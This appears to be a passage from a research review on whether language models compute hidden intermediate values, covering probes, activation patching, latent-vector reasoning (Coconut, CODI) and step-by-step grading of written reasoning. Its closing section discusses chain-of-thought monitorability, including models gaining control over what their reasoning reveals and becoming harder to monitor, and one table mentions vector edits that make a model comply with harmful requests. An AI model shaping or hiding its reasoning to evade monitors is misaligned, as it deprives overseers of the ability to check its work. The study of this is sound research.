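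The fourth step ranks the candidate against every other combination of the inputs, because networks encode numbers in a way that makes some combinations easier to read than others. The ranking is only descriptive, so a value can pass without coming first.

Finally, the protocol tests whether the network uses the value, with a narrow kind of patch that Shalev Merin calls a *clamp*. The clamp replaces only the part of the activations that distinguishes one value of a + b from another, substituting the same part from a partner problem. It leaves out directions that also encode the copied digits, since the patch could otherwise change the answer through them. The value counts as used if the clamp produces the predicted answer in at least 10 percentage points more of the pairs than a patch of random directions does. It counts as unused if the upper limit of the confidence interval for this advantage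 is below 2 points. Results in between are unclear.

### Testing the tests

Shalev Merin first applied these tests to cases where the correct result was clear. In one control, Qwen2.5-7B wrote short solutions such as "b = 5, a = 6", so its activations must hold b just before it writes b. Applying the clamp at that point changed the written b in 61% of pairs. Applying it to the written 5 changed a, four tokens later, in 81% of pairs. Random directions had no effect.

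The original test for the operation failed this control. It compared how accurately probes decoded a + b and a − b. Just before the 5, they decoded both almost perfectly, but they did the same for four random functions of the two digits. The activations at that point had a distinct code for every pair of digits, and a linear probe can attach any label to such codes. With every accuracy close to 1, the accuracies could barely differ. Shalev Merin then compared shares of variance instead, set the threshold, and tried the new test on fresh problems. It passed for the last step of the sum in Qwen2.5-7B and for the first step in Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B was a late replacement for a smaller model whose accuracy fell just short of the required 80%.

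Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch showed a limit of the new version. The task required an intermediate value that never appeared in the text and that the network used eight tokens later. In all five models, the clamp detected the value only at the position where the network used it. The operation test was positive at every position it scored, including filler tokens where the value was readable but unused. Passing the operation test is therefore evidence that a value is present, but only the clamp tests whether the network uses it.

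### An unwritten country

The most convincing control used recall rather than arithmetic. Shalev Merin had Qwen2.5-7B complete the sentence "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" for 1,038 cities. The model never writes the country's name, which researchers call the *bridge* between the two facts. The table compares the end of the city's name with the end of the prompt.

| Test | End of the city's name | End of the prompt |
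|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading the country | 0.94–0.96 from layer 8 | 0.92–1.00 from layer 12 |
| Answer switches after replacing all activations | 85% | 0% |
| Answer switches after replacing the country's directions | 79% | 0% |

The replacement activations in layers 8, 12 and 16 came from another city's prompt. A probe read the country about equally well at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but the answer depended on it only at the city's name. By layer 24, replacing the activations at the end of the prompt switched the answer every time, because the model had worked out the capital by then.

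*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar order. In the model it examines, the bridge becomes prominent at the words for the first relation. The final answer becomes more likely in later layers, at the words for the second relation.

The bridge, the intermediate answer that links the two steps, can also be wrong when the model states the first fact correctly. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 the second step reads the bridge from the middle layers until about layer 24 of 28. After fine-tuning on a changed fact, the model stated the new fact but still used the old one in two-step questions, so a separate test of the first step would have missed the error. At layer 24, the bridge's activations were closer to the new entity in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before the change.

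However, countries may be unusually easy bridges. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data. The best models combined the two facts without written reasoning 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. Success with countries is therefore weak evidence about how models handle unwritten numbers.

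### Hidden steps in a looped model

A looped language model runs the same layers several times before it answers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and make four passes through their layers. They match models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. The extra passes might work as a hidden chain of thought, as in models trained to reason in continuous vectors.

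Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a language model computes intermediate values it doesn't write down. When Ouro-1.4B answered school maths problems directly, Shalev Merin found that accuracy rose from 6.5% after one pass to 20% after two and 23% after four. But the second pass also helps a great deal on benchmarks without arithmetic.

The closer test used word problems with the answer a + b − c. For example, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, so 47 remain. The model never writes the intermediate total, 60. Shalev Merin looked for its last digit just after the model had the 4 and before it produced the 7. These are the shares of the remaining variance that the two candidates explained:

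| Problems | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers given | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Stickers taken | 0.1% | 0.8% |

$D_+$ is 0.2 points and $D_-$ is 0.7, so $I$ is 0.45 points. The needed value's average share is 0.7 points, which gives a ratio of about 0.64 (0.63 from unrounded values), well above the threshold of 0.30. The 4 also contains some information about the last digits, because it depends on whether they carry or borrow. Removing that information lowered the ratio to 0.57 and left a lead of only 0.1 points on the plus problems.

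Even a clear pass at this position would be ambiguous. The total of 60 is also the answer plus the number of stickers used, 47 + 13, so activations that hold the coming 7 and a copy of the 3 contain enough to reconstruct the last digit of 60. Looking earlier, before the model has read the 13, would avoid this problem. Shalev Merin found no sign of a running total at the end of the second sentence. But replacing all the activations there didn't change the answer, whereas replacing those at the second number's token changed it in 91% of pairs. The model takes that number directly from its token, so the end of the sentence may be the wrong place to look.

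The interventions were inconclusive. Clamping the directions for the answer during the first three passes switched the written digit in 91% of pairs. Clamping the directions for a + b switched it in about 4%, compared with 0.3% for random directions. Clamping the directions for a − b switched it more often than clamping those for a + b, so a + b counts as unused under the original rule. In the small transformers, however, a value often counted as unused under that rule even though the network certainly used it. Compared with random directions alone, the effect of clamping a + b is slightly above zero, but too small to show whether the model uses it.

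### Sub-answers before the chain of thought

A standard language model might work out the answer while reading the problem and then write a chain of thought that merely leads up to it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this on problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3. They trained a separate linear probe for every token position and layer, and counted a value as computed at the first position where probe accuracy passed 90%.

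In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on activations before the chain of thought predicted the sub-answer B with 50.5% accuracy and the answer A with 17.9%. During the chain, both accuracies were close to 100%. Eight other models showed the same pattern. Patching activations in the chain also changed the final answer much more than patching activations in the problem. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute sub-answers as they write.

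One of their results suggests that the 50.5% doesn't reflect preparation for the answer. When they added an equation that the answer doesn't need, C = 4 + 5, the probes read C before the chain with 43.7% accuracy, close to the 47.7% for B. The model may add up everything it reads, or the probes may be working from the digits.

Shalev Merin repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and used a probe to read the sub-answer before the chain with an accuracy of 0.64. The activations combined the two digits beyond the copy ceiling, but the test for the operation gave an unclear result. At the last token of the prompt, the same kind of probe read one of the two original digits with an accuracy of only 0.59, although a test with minimal pairs read it perfectly. The 90% rule would therefore count that digit as missing there, even though it is printed in the question.

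The clamp showed why a sub-answer might seem to be in use early. In the short format "b = 5, a = 6", replacing all the activations at the end of b's equation changed the written b in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the directions for the copied digit at that position also changed it in 96%. Replacing the directions for b changed it in 30% of pairs when they still overlapped with those for the copied digit, and in 2% once the overlap was removed. The model therefore took almost entirely the copied digit from this position.

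### Answering without a chain

In the harder case, where the model has to answer at once, Kudo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B got 77.8% of the problems right and that no probe reached the 90% threshold. They suggest that when a model fails, its activations may not contain the sub-answer either. But 90% is a demanding threshold for a model that is right less than 80% of the time.

Shalev Merin's clamp was also unreliable here. Removing the directions for the copied digits and for the answer left only 35–54% of the directions for b, and in the small transformers the clamp could miss a value the model used when it kept so little of that value's directions. Shalev Merin therefore replaced all the activations in every layer at the five tokens between b's equation and the position that produces the answer. If the model carries b through those tokens, this must replace it.

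The pairs of problems were chosen so that a carried sub-answer would produce a distinctive mistake. For example, one problem might be a = 1 + b with b = 3 + 2, and its partner a = 2 + b with b = 3 + 1. Both answers are 6. If the five tokens carry b, replacing their activations in the first problem with the partner's should change b to 4, and the model should answer 1 + 4 = 5, which is wrong for both problems. The model gave the predicted wrong answer in 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activations at the token of the digit that differed in b's equation produced it in 88–90%. The model therefore didn't carry b on its own from the equation to the answer.

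Pairs with equal answers can't show whether the model carries a finished answer, so Shalev Merin also tested pairs with the same first number but different answers. Replacing the five tokens gave the partner's answer in about 8% of these pairs, below the study's threshold of 10%. Most of the effect came from the equals sign just before the answer. This token may hold a weak version of the answer, or copies of the digits that the model combines with the first number.

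These results fit Kudo and colleagues' conclusion that the model doesn't compute the sub-answer while reading the problem and store it for later. They come from one model, on single-digit problems that it answered correctly. Replacing a digit's activations still changed many answers after layer 22 of 28, but almost none after layer 23, so the model computes the answer late, directly from the digits. It might add 3 and 2 and then add 1, or it might look up the answer to all three digits in a single step, without computing the 5.

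## Reasoning carried in vectors instead of words

When Qwen2.5-7B answered an equation problem at once, it had nowhere to keep a sub-answer except in the activations of ordinary tokens. *Latent reasoning* models have extra positions for this. Before answering, they produce a short series of vectors, usually between five and ten, in place of written steps. (The looped models in the previous section repeat their layers instead of adding positions.)

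An ordinary language model turns its last layer's activations into a word and reads that word back in as its next input, which discards everything in the activations except the choice of word. A latent reasoning model feeds the activations back directly. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which applies the method to chess, explains that the vector takes the place of a word's embedding, although the model never chose a word. If $x$ is the question and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the vectors so far, the next one is

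$$v_{k+1} = g\big(F(x, v_1, \dots, v_k)\big)$$

Here $F$ gives the transformer's last-layer activations at the last position, and $g$ is either the identity function or a small learned layer. Reasoning in vectors takes fewer steps than writing the reasoning out, but it leaves no written steps for people to check. Unless researchers examine the vectors, a correct answer is the only evidence that the steps were correct.

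### Coconut and CODI

Most of the research uses two training methods. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, first trains the model to write out its reasoning. Each later stage replaces more of the written steps with vectors, until only the vectors and the answer remain. The loss covers only the remaining text, so it doesn't specify what a vector should contain.

CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one network in two modes. The teacher mode writes out the steps and the answer, and the student mode produces a fixed number of vectors and then the answer. In outline, the loss is

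$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \lVert h_{\text{teacher}} - h_{\text{student}} \rVert_1$$

The last term compares the two modes' activations $h$ just before the answer, and its gradient changes only the student mode. Unlike the hint losses in the CLRS benchmark, neither method penalises a wrong intermediate value in a vector.

The vectors can still come to hold intermediate values. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues found that a CODI model solved three-step maths problems by storing the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six vectors.

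### A polynomial with known steps

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a task with a complete reference trace. Each step multiplies the current value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 3, 20 and 7, the trace is 3, 11, 28. This problem has two steps and one intermediate value, 11.

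Liang and Pan read the vectors with linear probes and the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output decoder to activations from earlier layers and positions. In two-step problems, the lens gave the correct intermediate value an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six vectors, compared with 0.02 for guessing. The linear probes recovered this value almost perfectly.

They then tested whether the model used the value. In one test, they took two problems with the same last input but different intermediate values, and replaced one vector with its counterpart from the other problem. In another, they blocked the answer position from attending to all but one of the vectors and the markers around them.

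| Test | Start marker | Vector 1 | Vector 2 | Vector 5 | Vector 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives the other problem's answer after a swap here | 90% | 80% | 72% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Accuracy when the answer position can attend only here | 5% | 87% | 97% | 47% | 28% |

The swaps alone don't show whether the model can use the copies of the value in the last two vectors. With all of these positions blocked, accuracy was 3.8%, and access to the fifth vector alone raised it to 47%, so the model can use that copy. Swapping the fifth vector probably has no effect because the answer position can still read the original value from earlier vectors. An early swap also changes the vectors the model computes afterwards, so fewer correct copies remain.

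The last input bypasses the vectors. When Liang and Pan changed this input and then restored the original activations at the vectors, the model never recovered the right answer. Restoring the original activations at the answer position brought accuracy back to 100%, so the model combines the last input with the intermediate value at that position.

Three-step problems have two intermediate values. In most training runs, the first appeared early in the vectors and the second near the marker that ends them. In some runs, only the second appeared.

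On problems with four or more steps, up to the longest at 31, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate values. In a five-step problem, for example, the fourth value appeared in the early vectors and the fifth in the late ones, but they could not read the second or third. Extra vectors did not reliably help. On 31-step problems, models with 1 to 20 vectors showed much the same pattern.

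### Why early steps can disappear

The task partly explains the missing steps, because some inputs erase information. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so the rest of the calculation doesn't depend on which of the two came before. If the input and the modulus have a greatest common factor of $d$, the step merges values in groups of $d$. With a prime modulus, no step merges values, so every earlier difference can still affect the answer.

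The table shows the share of possible inputs that merge values for five moduli, and the accuracy of three kinds of models on problems of up to 31 steps.

| Modulus | Inputs that merge values | Written steps | CODI | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0% | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 49 | 13% | 100% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 45 | 45% | 100% | 67.1% | 39.9% |
| 50 | 59% | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| 48 | 66% | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |

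CODI tends to do better when more inputs merge values, but modulus 50 doesn't fit the pattern well. With modulus 41, even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same contrast with random lookup tables, where they could set how many operations merge values. The difficulty of the arithmetic also matters, since with modulus 43, another prime, even the model that wrote out its steps reached only 29%.

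Skipping early steps is therefore sometimes a reasonable shortcut, but it can reduce accuracy. With modulus 50, CODI fails on more than half of the problems, while the model with written steps solves them all. When CODI holds the correct last intermediate value, it must have used whatever earlier information still matters. It may have done so without computing each value in turn, or in a form that the probes and the lens can't read.

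### Removing one vector at a time

Most benchmark questions have no such trace, but researchers can still test how much the answer depends on each vector. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They replaced one of the six vectors with zeros, let the model recompute everything after it and counted how often the final answer changed.

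On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, removing a single vector changed 10–20% or more of the answers in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the figure was mostly below 10%. The vectors in the middle often mattered most. Coconut models were generally more sensitive than CODI models, and larger models less sensitive than smaller ones.

The information in a vector may be necessary even if zeroing the vector has little effect, because another vector may hold a copy, as in the polynomial task. A large effect can also mislead, because all-zero vectors never occur in normal use and may make the model malfunction. To check for this, Li and colleagues tried five other replacements in one CODI model, including average vectors and added noise, and the pattern across steps stayed similar.

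They also measured how removing one step changed the answer probabilities at each later step. In written reasoning, most of the effect was on the next step. In vector reasoning, the effect often skipped several steps, and in Coconut an early vector frequently affected the last one directly. The order of the vectors therefore doesn't reliably show the order of the computation.

To find out when the answer becomes readable, the researchers stopped the model after each vector and made it answer. They counted a question as solved from the first correct answer on, even if a later answer was wrong. On CommonsenseQA, most of the questions that the model could solve were solved within the first few vectors. On GSM8K, the number solved often kept rising up to the sixth vector. Luck could account for part of the curve on CommonsenseQA, where questions have five options. Six independent random guesses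 would include the right option 74% of the time, although a model's successive answers are not independent. Luck is a much less likely explanation on GSM8K, where the answers are open-ended numbers.

### Placeholders or reasoning steps?

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Coconut's vectors are uninterpretable placeholders. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) concluded that such vectors are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps and that researchers can steer them. The two studies have similar results where their tests overlap.

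| | Zhang and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Coconut, 7–8 billion parameters | Coconut and CODI, 3–8 billion parameters |
| Training data | Logic puzzles | School maths |
| Answers that change with another question's vectors | 8–23% | 2.5% |
| Answers that change with another question's written steps | 53–75% | 95% |
| Effect of targeted edits to the vectors | Under 10% succeed on harmful requests | 21.5–24.1% of answers change |

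The two studies' experiments are most similar in the third row, where the study that calls the vectors meaningful found the smaller effect. Chang and colleagues also removed all the vectors at once, which changed only 10.7% of answers. Zhang and colleagues replaced each question's vectors with those from other questions, and one Llama model's accuracy on a general-knowledge exam went from 60.9% to 61.0%. When the model wrote out its reasoning, swapping the written steps lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%.

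For their targeted edits, Zhang and colleagues made the smallest change that stopped a probe from classifying a request as harmful, then checked whether the model complied. Chang and colleagues moved an early vector either towards one from a similar solved problem or in the direction that made the correct answer more likely. This second edit requires knowing the correct answer. Its success shows that the output is sensitive to the vector, but the edit could work just as well on a vector with no reasoning in it.

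Chang and colleagues also interpret their swaps of vectors between problems as evidence that the vectors transfer a plan. However, 48.3% of the swaps shifted the model towards the other problem's answer, and about half would do so if the shifts were random. Their stronger evidence is that a linear map could predict the activations of written steps from the vectors, which shows that the information can be read from them. Steering based on such findings raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

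The evidence that the vectors are placeholders is also limited. A model that learned to use its vectors on logic puzzles may not have needed them much for a general-knowledge exam. It may not have needed them for the puzzles either. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that on logic datasets, Coconut and CODI models can give the same answers without using their vectors at all.

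### The same method on two tasks

The two studies differ in too many ways for their results alone to show how much the task matters. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) used the same base model for both tasks, training GPT-2 small separately on GSM8K and on questions that require following links through a graph. One of their controls used Coconut's training stages but replaced the vectors with ones that were learned in training and were the same for every question. The table gives accuracy with the vectors and then without them.

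| Model | Graph questions | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% / 97.8% | 35.7% / 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% / 80.0% | 41.8% / 25.6% |
| Fixed learned vectors | 95.4% / 95.6% | 26.4% / 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0% / 91.8% | 30.8% / 39.1% |

Coconut and CODI didn't need their vectors on the graph questions but did much worse in maths without them. Removing the vectors improved the maths score of the model in the last row. This is probably because the mixed stages kept training it to write out its steps, and it went back to doing so without the vectors. It then scored 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a model trained only on written steps. Removing the vectors can therefore change how a model answers as well as what information it has.

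Aswal and colleagues also gave the models a different question and inserted the vectors from the original one. On maths questions, inserting all the vectors together moved Coconut's and CODI's outputs strongly back towards the original answer, but on graph questions it had no effect. The maths result is good evidence that the vectors contained information about the particular problem and that these small models used it.

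The larger models that Chang and colleagues tested on maths depended much less on their vectors. Model size is a plausible reason, since Li and colleagues also found that larger models were less sensitive. A larger model may be able to work out more of the answer directly from the question.

Readable patterns didn't reveal any of these differences. Hao and colleagues had interpreted Coconut's vectors as a search that considers several routes through the graph at once, but the model with fixed vectors showed the same pattern. In maths, the logit lens decoded correct intermediate results from the fixed-vector model more often than from CODI. This is possible because the activations at those positions still depend on the question, even though the input vectors are fixed.

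### Does the content have to match the question?

Vectors can help a model without containing any reasoning about the question. A *soft prompt* is a set of vectors learned during training and then kept the same for every input. It can improve answers by putting the model in a suitable mode, much as a written instruction does. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (Lu, Li and Bian, 2026) tests whether latent reasoning in chemistry helps in the same way. It mainly studies LatentChem, an 8-billion-parameter model that produces ten vectors before it describes a molecule or modifies one to improve a property.

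When Lu and colleagues gave the model another molecule's vectors, its description score hardly changed, and its scores on six modification tasks stayed at 94.5–103.3% of the originals. With a single set of vectors averaged over 40 molecules outside the test, the model kept 96.7–101.6% of its original scores across all seven tasks. But removing the vectors altogether lowered the description score from 0.156 to 0.061.

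Much of that fall came from a change of format. With its vectors, LatentChem usually gave a direct answer, which averaged 123 words. Without them, it wrote numbered steps followed by an answer of about 17 words, although the whole response was nearly as long. The score compares only the final answer with a reference description, so the chemistry in the steps did not count. When Lu and colleagues had another language model judge the full responses, its judgments showed no clear difference in correctness.

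The vectors did contain readable facts about each molecule, such as its number of rings. But 96% of their variance in the description task came from a path that all the molecules shared, so exchanging two molecules' vectors changed them only slightly. Lu and colleagues therefore trained more models with vectors that varied more between molecules, but exchanging the vectors still had little effect. They also trained matching models with soft prompts. These predicted 77.5–78% of reaction products correctly, compared with 77% for the latent reasoning models. Each figure comes from a single training run.

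These experiments split the benefit of the vectors into two parts. If $A$ is the model's score under each condition, then

$$A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{fixed}}) + (A_{\text{fixed}} - A_{\text{none}})$$

Vectors can improve a model's score because they were made for the specific question, or because having suitable vectors helps at all. Comparing only the scores with and without vectors does not separate these benefits. In LatentChem's descriptions, the benefit of vectors made for the specific question was about zero.

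The replacement vectors have to be realistic for this to work. All-zero vectors gave a description score of 0.08, compared with 0.15 for average vectors. The fixed vectors should come from questions outside the test, or from training a soft prompt on the same data. Researchers who exchange vectors between two questions should choose questions with different answers, so that they can see whether the model moves towards the other answer.

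If accuracy doesn't fall when the vectors are exchanged, they may still contain reasoning that the model can also recover from the question. LatentChem always had access to the molecule, and it had already used its own vectors to refine its representation of the molecule before Lu and colleagues exchanged them. For the descriptions, they ruled out this refinement as the explanation by using the unrefined representation, with which the fixed vectors scored 0.153 and the molecule's own scored 0.148. Changing the question as well, as Aswal and colleagues did, is a more direct way to detect information in the vectors that the model would otherwise get from the question.

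In the GPT-2 experiments, Coconut scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the model with fixed learned vectors on the graph questions and 9.3 points higher in school maths. Both models went through the same training stages, so these differences estimate the benefit of feeding vectors back.

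## Written reasoning graded step by step

People and programs can check the steps of written reasoning without a probe, whereas checking latent reasoning requires one. Whether the steps are correct is a separate question from whether they describe what the network computed.

In the earlier problem, where a = 1 + b and b = 2 + 3, a model that writes "b = 5, so a = 6" has written correct steps. But those steps don't describe how it got its answer if it looked up the 6 directly from the three digits and would have answered 6 whatever it had written for b. Another model might miscalculate b as 6, write that down and use it to get 7. Its written steps accurately describe its computation, even though the computation is wrong.

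### Feedback on answers and on steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) is an early comparison of errors in final answers and errors in reasoning steps. Outcome-based feedback tells a model in training only whether its final answer is right, while process-based feedback grades its steps and needs more labels. Both led to similar final-answer error, but feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped keep errors in the steps low as well. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome-based feedback where people or programs can check answers reliably. The steps matter more where answers can't be checked reliably, or where the reasoning is itself of interest, as in education.

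### Physics solutions with a false step

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) graded answers and steps separately for much stronger models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated the labels for all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

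The annotators judged the final answer and, separately, looked for the first step with a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. They did not count skipped derivations or abandoned approaches as errors. A false claim counted even if the model later corrected it or never used it. For example, if a body starts at height R and step 2 gives the height as 2R, then step 2 is the first false step, even if a separate mistake in step 7 made the final answer wrong.

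These two judgments allow four combinations:

| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 130 (54.9%) | 24 (10.1%) |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 (35.0%) |

The empty cell is expected, because a solution with a wrong answer makes a false claim in at least its last step. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (15.6%) had a false step that checking only the final answer would miss.

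Most of these errors did little harm. Eight were in explorations or were mistakes the model repaired, seven were side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the requested result. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument. Part of one question asked whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "falls", but its reason was that an amplitude decreases, which is the wrong quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

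The 15.6% is also less certain than the answer scores. The physicists and the language models agreed on 95.6% of the answers, but they agreed only 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions in question. The graders also had the correct answers, which may have made them overlook subtle errors in solutions that reached the right result.

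### Graders that know the answer

Yeadon and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind when they asked eight other language models to find the errors. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions a grader flags and the share of clean solutions it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The graders averaged 0.637 without the correct answer and 0.796 with it.

Nearly all of the extra detections were in solutions with wrong answers, which can be caught by comparing the final answer with the correct one, so they are weak evidence of better checking of the reasoning. The share that the graders flagged rose by 30 percentage points in those solutions and fell by 8 points, which could be chance, in solutions with a correct answer but a false step. A program that only compared the answers would catch all 83 solutions with wrong answers, miss all 24 with a correct answer but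 a false step, and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be (83/107 + 1)/2 = 0.888, higher than any of the eight graders scored without the answer.

To isolate the effect, Yeadon and colleagues kept the solutions the same and changed the answer presented as correct. When seven of the graders received a solution's own wrong answer as the reference, the share of flawed solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a grader had found the exact first false step without a reference. The grader passed the solution in 2 of these cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one.

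The opposite swap made the graders find errors that weren't there. When they were given a wrong reference answer for error-free solutions, the share they flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new flags were on a step inside the argument rather than the conclusion. Reference answers can also be wrong without a swap. Yeadon and colleagues judged the benchmark's own answer incorrect or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

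A test of step grading should therefore include a condition without the correct answer and report results separately for correct and wrong solutions. Grading steps one at a time, with the later steps hidden, did not solve the problem. Balanced accuracy with this procedure was 0.614, although it also gives a grader more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Correct answers from flawed searches

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, turned the problem of good answers from bad steps into a single measure. They studied systems that answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times, and calculated

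$$P(\text{at least one flawed step before the answer} \mid \text{correct answer})$$

The PRO-Step method first trains a small model to judge whether a step is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it. The answering system then learns which of several candidate steps to prefer, based on these judgments and the quality of the final answers. A control version chooses among the same candidates using only the final answers.

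The table covers 1,500 questions. Search-R1 is trained on final answers, while StepSearch and ReasonRAG also use rewards for individual steps. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| System | Correct answers | Share with a flawed step | Correct with no flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-Step | 474 | 26.8% | 347 |
| Control trained on final answers | 447 | 40.3% | 267 |
| Search-R1 | 439 | 33.3% | 293 |
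| StepSearch | 457 | 33.0% | 306 |
| ReasonRAG | 430 | 21.6% | 337 |

The control is the fairest comparison because it differs from PRO-Step only in how it chooses the preferred steps. Judging the steps lowered the share of correct answers that had a flawed step by 13.5 percentage points and produced more correct answers. ReasonRAG has a lower share than PRO-Step, but the difference is not statistically significant, and ReasonRAG answers fewer questions correctly. This share ignores wrong answers, so a system could improve its score by failing on the questions where it reasons badly. The measure in the last column avoids this problem, and PRO-Step and ReasonRAG are nearly tied on it.

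These percentages are not comparable with the 15.6% for physics because Kim and colleagues count a step as bad unless it contributes something. They count a vague or repeated search as bad even if it contains no false claim.

Another language model, QwQ-32B, graded the steps. In an audit, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with it on 91% of answer steps, 77% of search steps and 56% of steps that contained only reasoning. The measure leaves out the answer steps, so it relies on the labels the two models agreed on least. QwQ-32B saw the correct answer when it graded the training data. If the test used the same prompt, the grader may have been too lenient, since every solution it graded for this measure had a correct answer.

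### Running the written steps

In algebra, a program can grade the steps exactly. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained versions of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve equations such as

$$-4(2x+13)+10=-122$$

The model writes one operation at a time: subtract 10 from both sides, divide both sides by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2. It then gives the answer, 10. One version also writes the current equation after every operation, others write it less often, and one writes only the operations.

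To score the final answer, a program reads the integers after the answer marker and compares them with the solution. To score the derivation, it ignores any equations the model wrote and applies the written operations, in order, to the original problem. The derivation counts as correct only if this produces the simplified solution, here x = 10, and the final answer is also correct. Derivation accuracy therefore can't exceed final-answer accuracy, and the gap between them is the share of problems the model answered correctly despite a failed derivation.

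Nadgir and colleagues also disturbed the reasoning by sometimes putting a random operation in place of the model's next one. Suppose the text says "add 5 to both sides" after the first subtraction. This doesn't change the solution, but the model has to undo it. If the model carries on as though nothing had happened, its remaining operations lead to

$$x - 0.625 = 9.375$$

The model may still give the correct answer, 10, even though its operations haven't isolated x. This test checks whether the written operations are enough to reach the answer. A search for false claims would not catch the problem, because every equation along the way is true.

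| | Equation after every operation | Operations only |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy | 97.3% | 58.7% |
| Correct answers with a failed derivation | 0% | 16.6% |
| The same, with random operations | at most 3% | up to 35% |

A version that answered at once, with no written reasoning, scored 56.4%. Writing the operations alone therefore added almost nothing to accuracy.

With a 20% chance of a random operation at each step, the operations-only model gave 473 correct answers and the model that writes equations gave 333, although the equation-writing model had higher derivation accuracy. The operations-only model did better on answers because it relied less on the text.

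### Whether the answer depends on the text

A program can also check each written equation in two ways. It can start from the previous written equation and apply the operations since then, or start from the original problem and apply all the operations so far. An equation that passes only the first check has inherited an earlier mistake. Mistakes tend to carry forward this way in models that write equations often. When models write equations rarely, a correct equation more often follows a wrong one, so the model can't have derived it from the wrong equation alone.

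Nadgir and colleagues then performed an interchange intervention on the text. They gave a model the first part of a correct solution and replaced the next equation with one from another problem. Models that had learned to write the equation often ignored the earlier reasoning and solved the inserted equation. The others did so less reliably.

This is good evidence that the written equations can affect the answer, at least in small models trained to use them. It doesn't show that the text is complete, because a model can use every step it writes and still base its answer partly on something it leaves out.

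### What written reasoning leaves out

One way to find omissions is to plant an influence and check whether it appears in the written reasoning. MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark, does this by inserting a cue to the answer in the prompt. Yeadon and colleagues report that the cue is harder to detect from the reasoning when it mainly affects the final response than when an added condition also shapes the intermediate steps.

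In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues studied two abilities that could make such omissions more common. The first is solving problems without written reasoning, which lets a model reach an answer without putting the steps in the text. At OpenAI, this ability improved as base models got better at predicting text, and with some changes to the architecture. The second is controlling what the reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can increase this control, and so can training on text generated by other models. They call both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that, in pre-release tests, several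 properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

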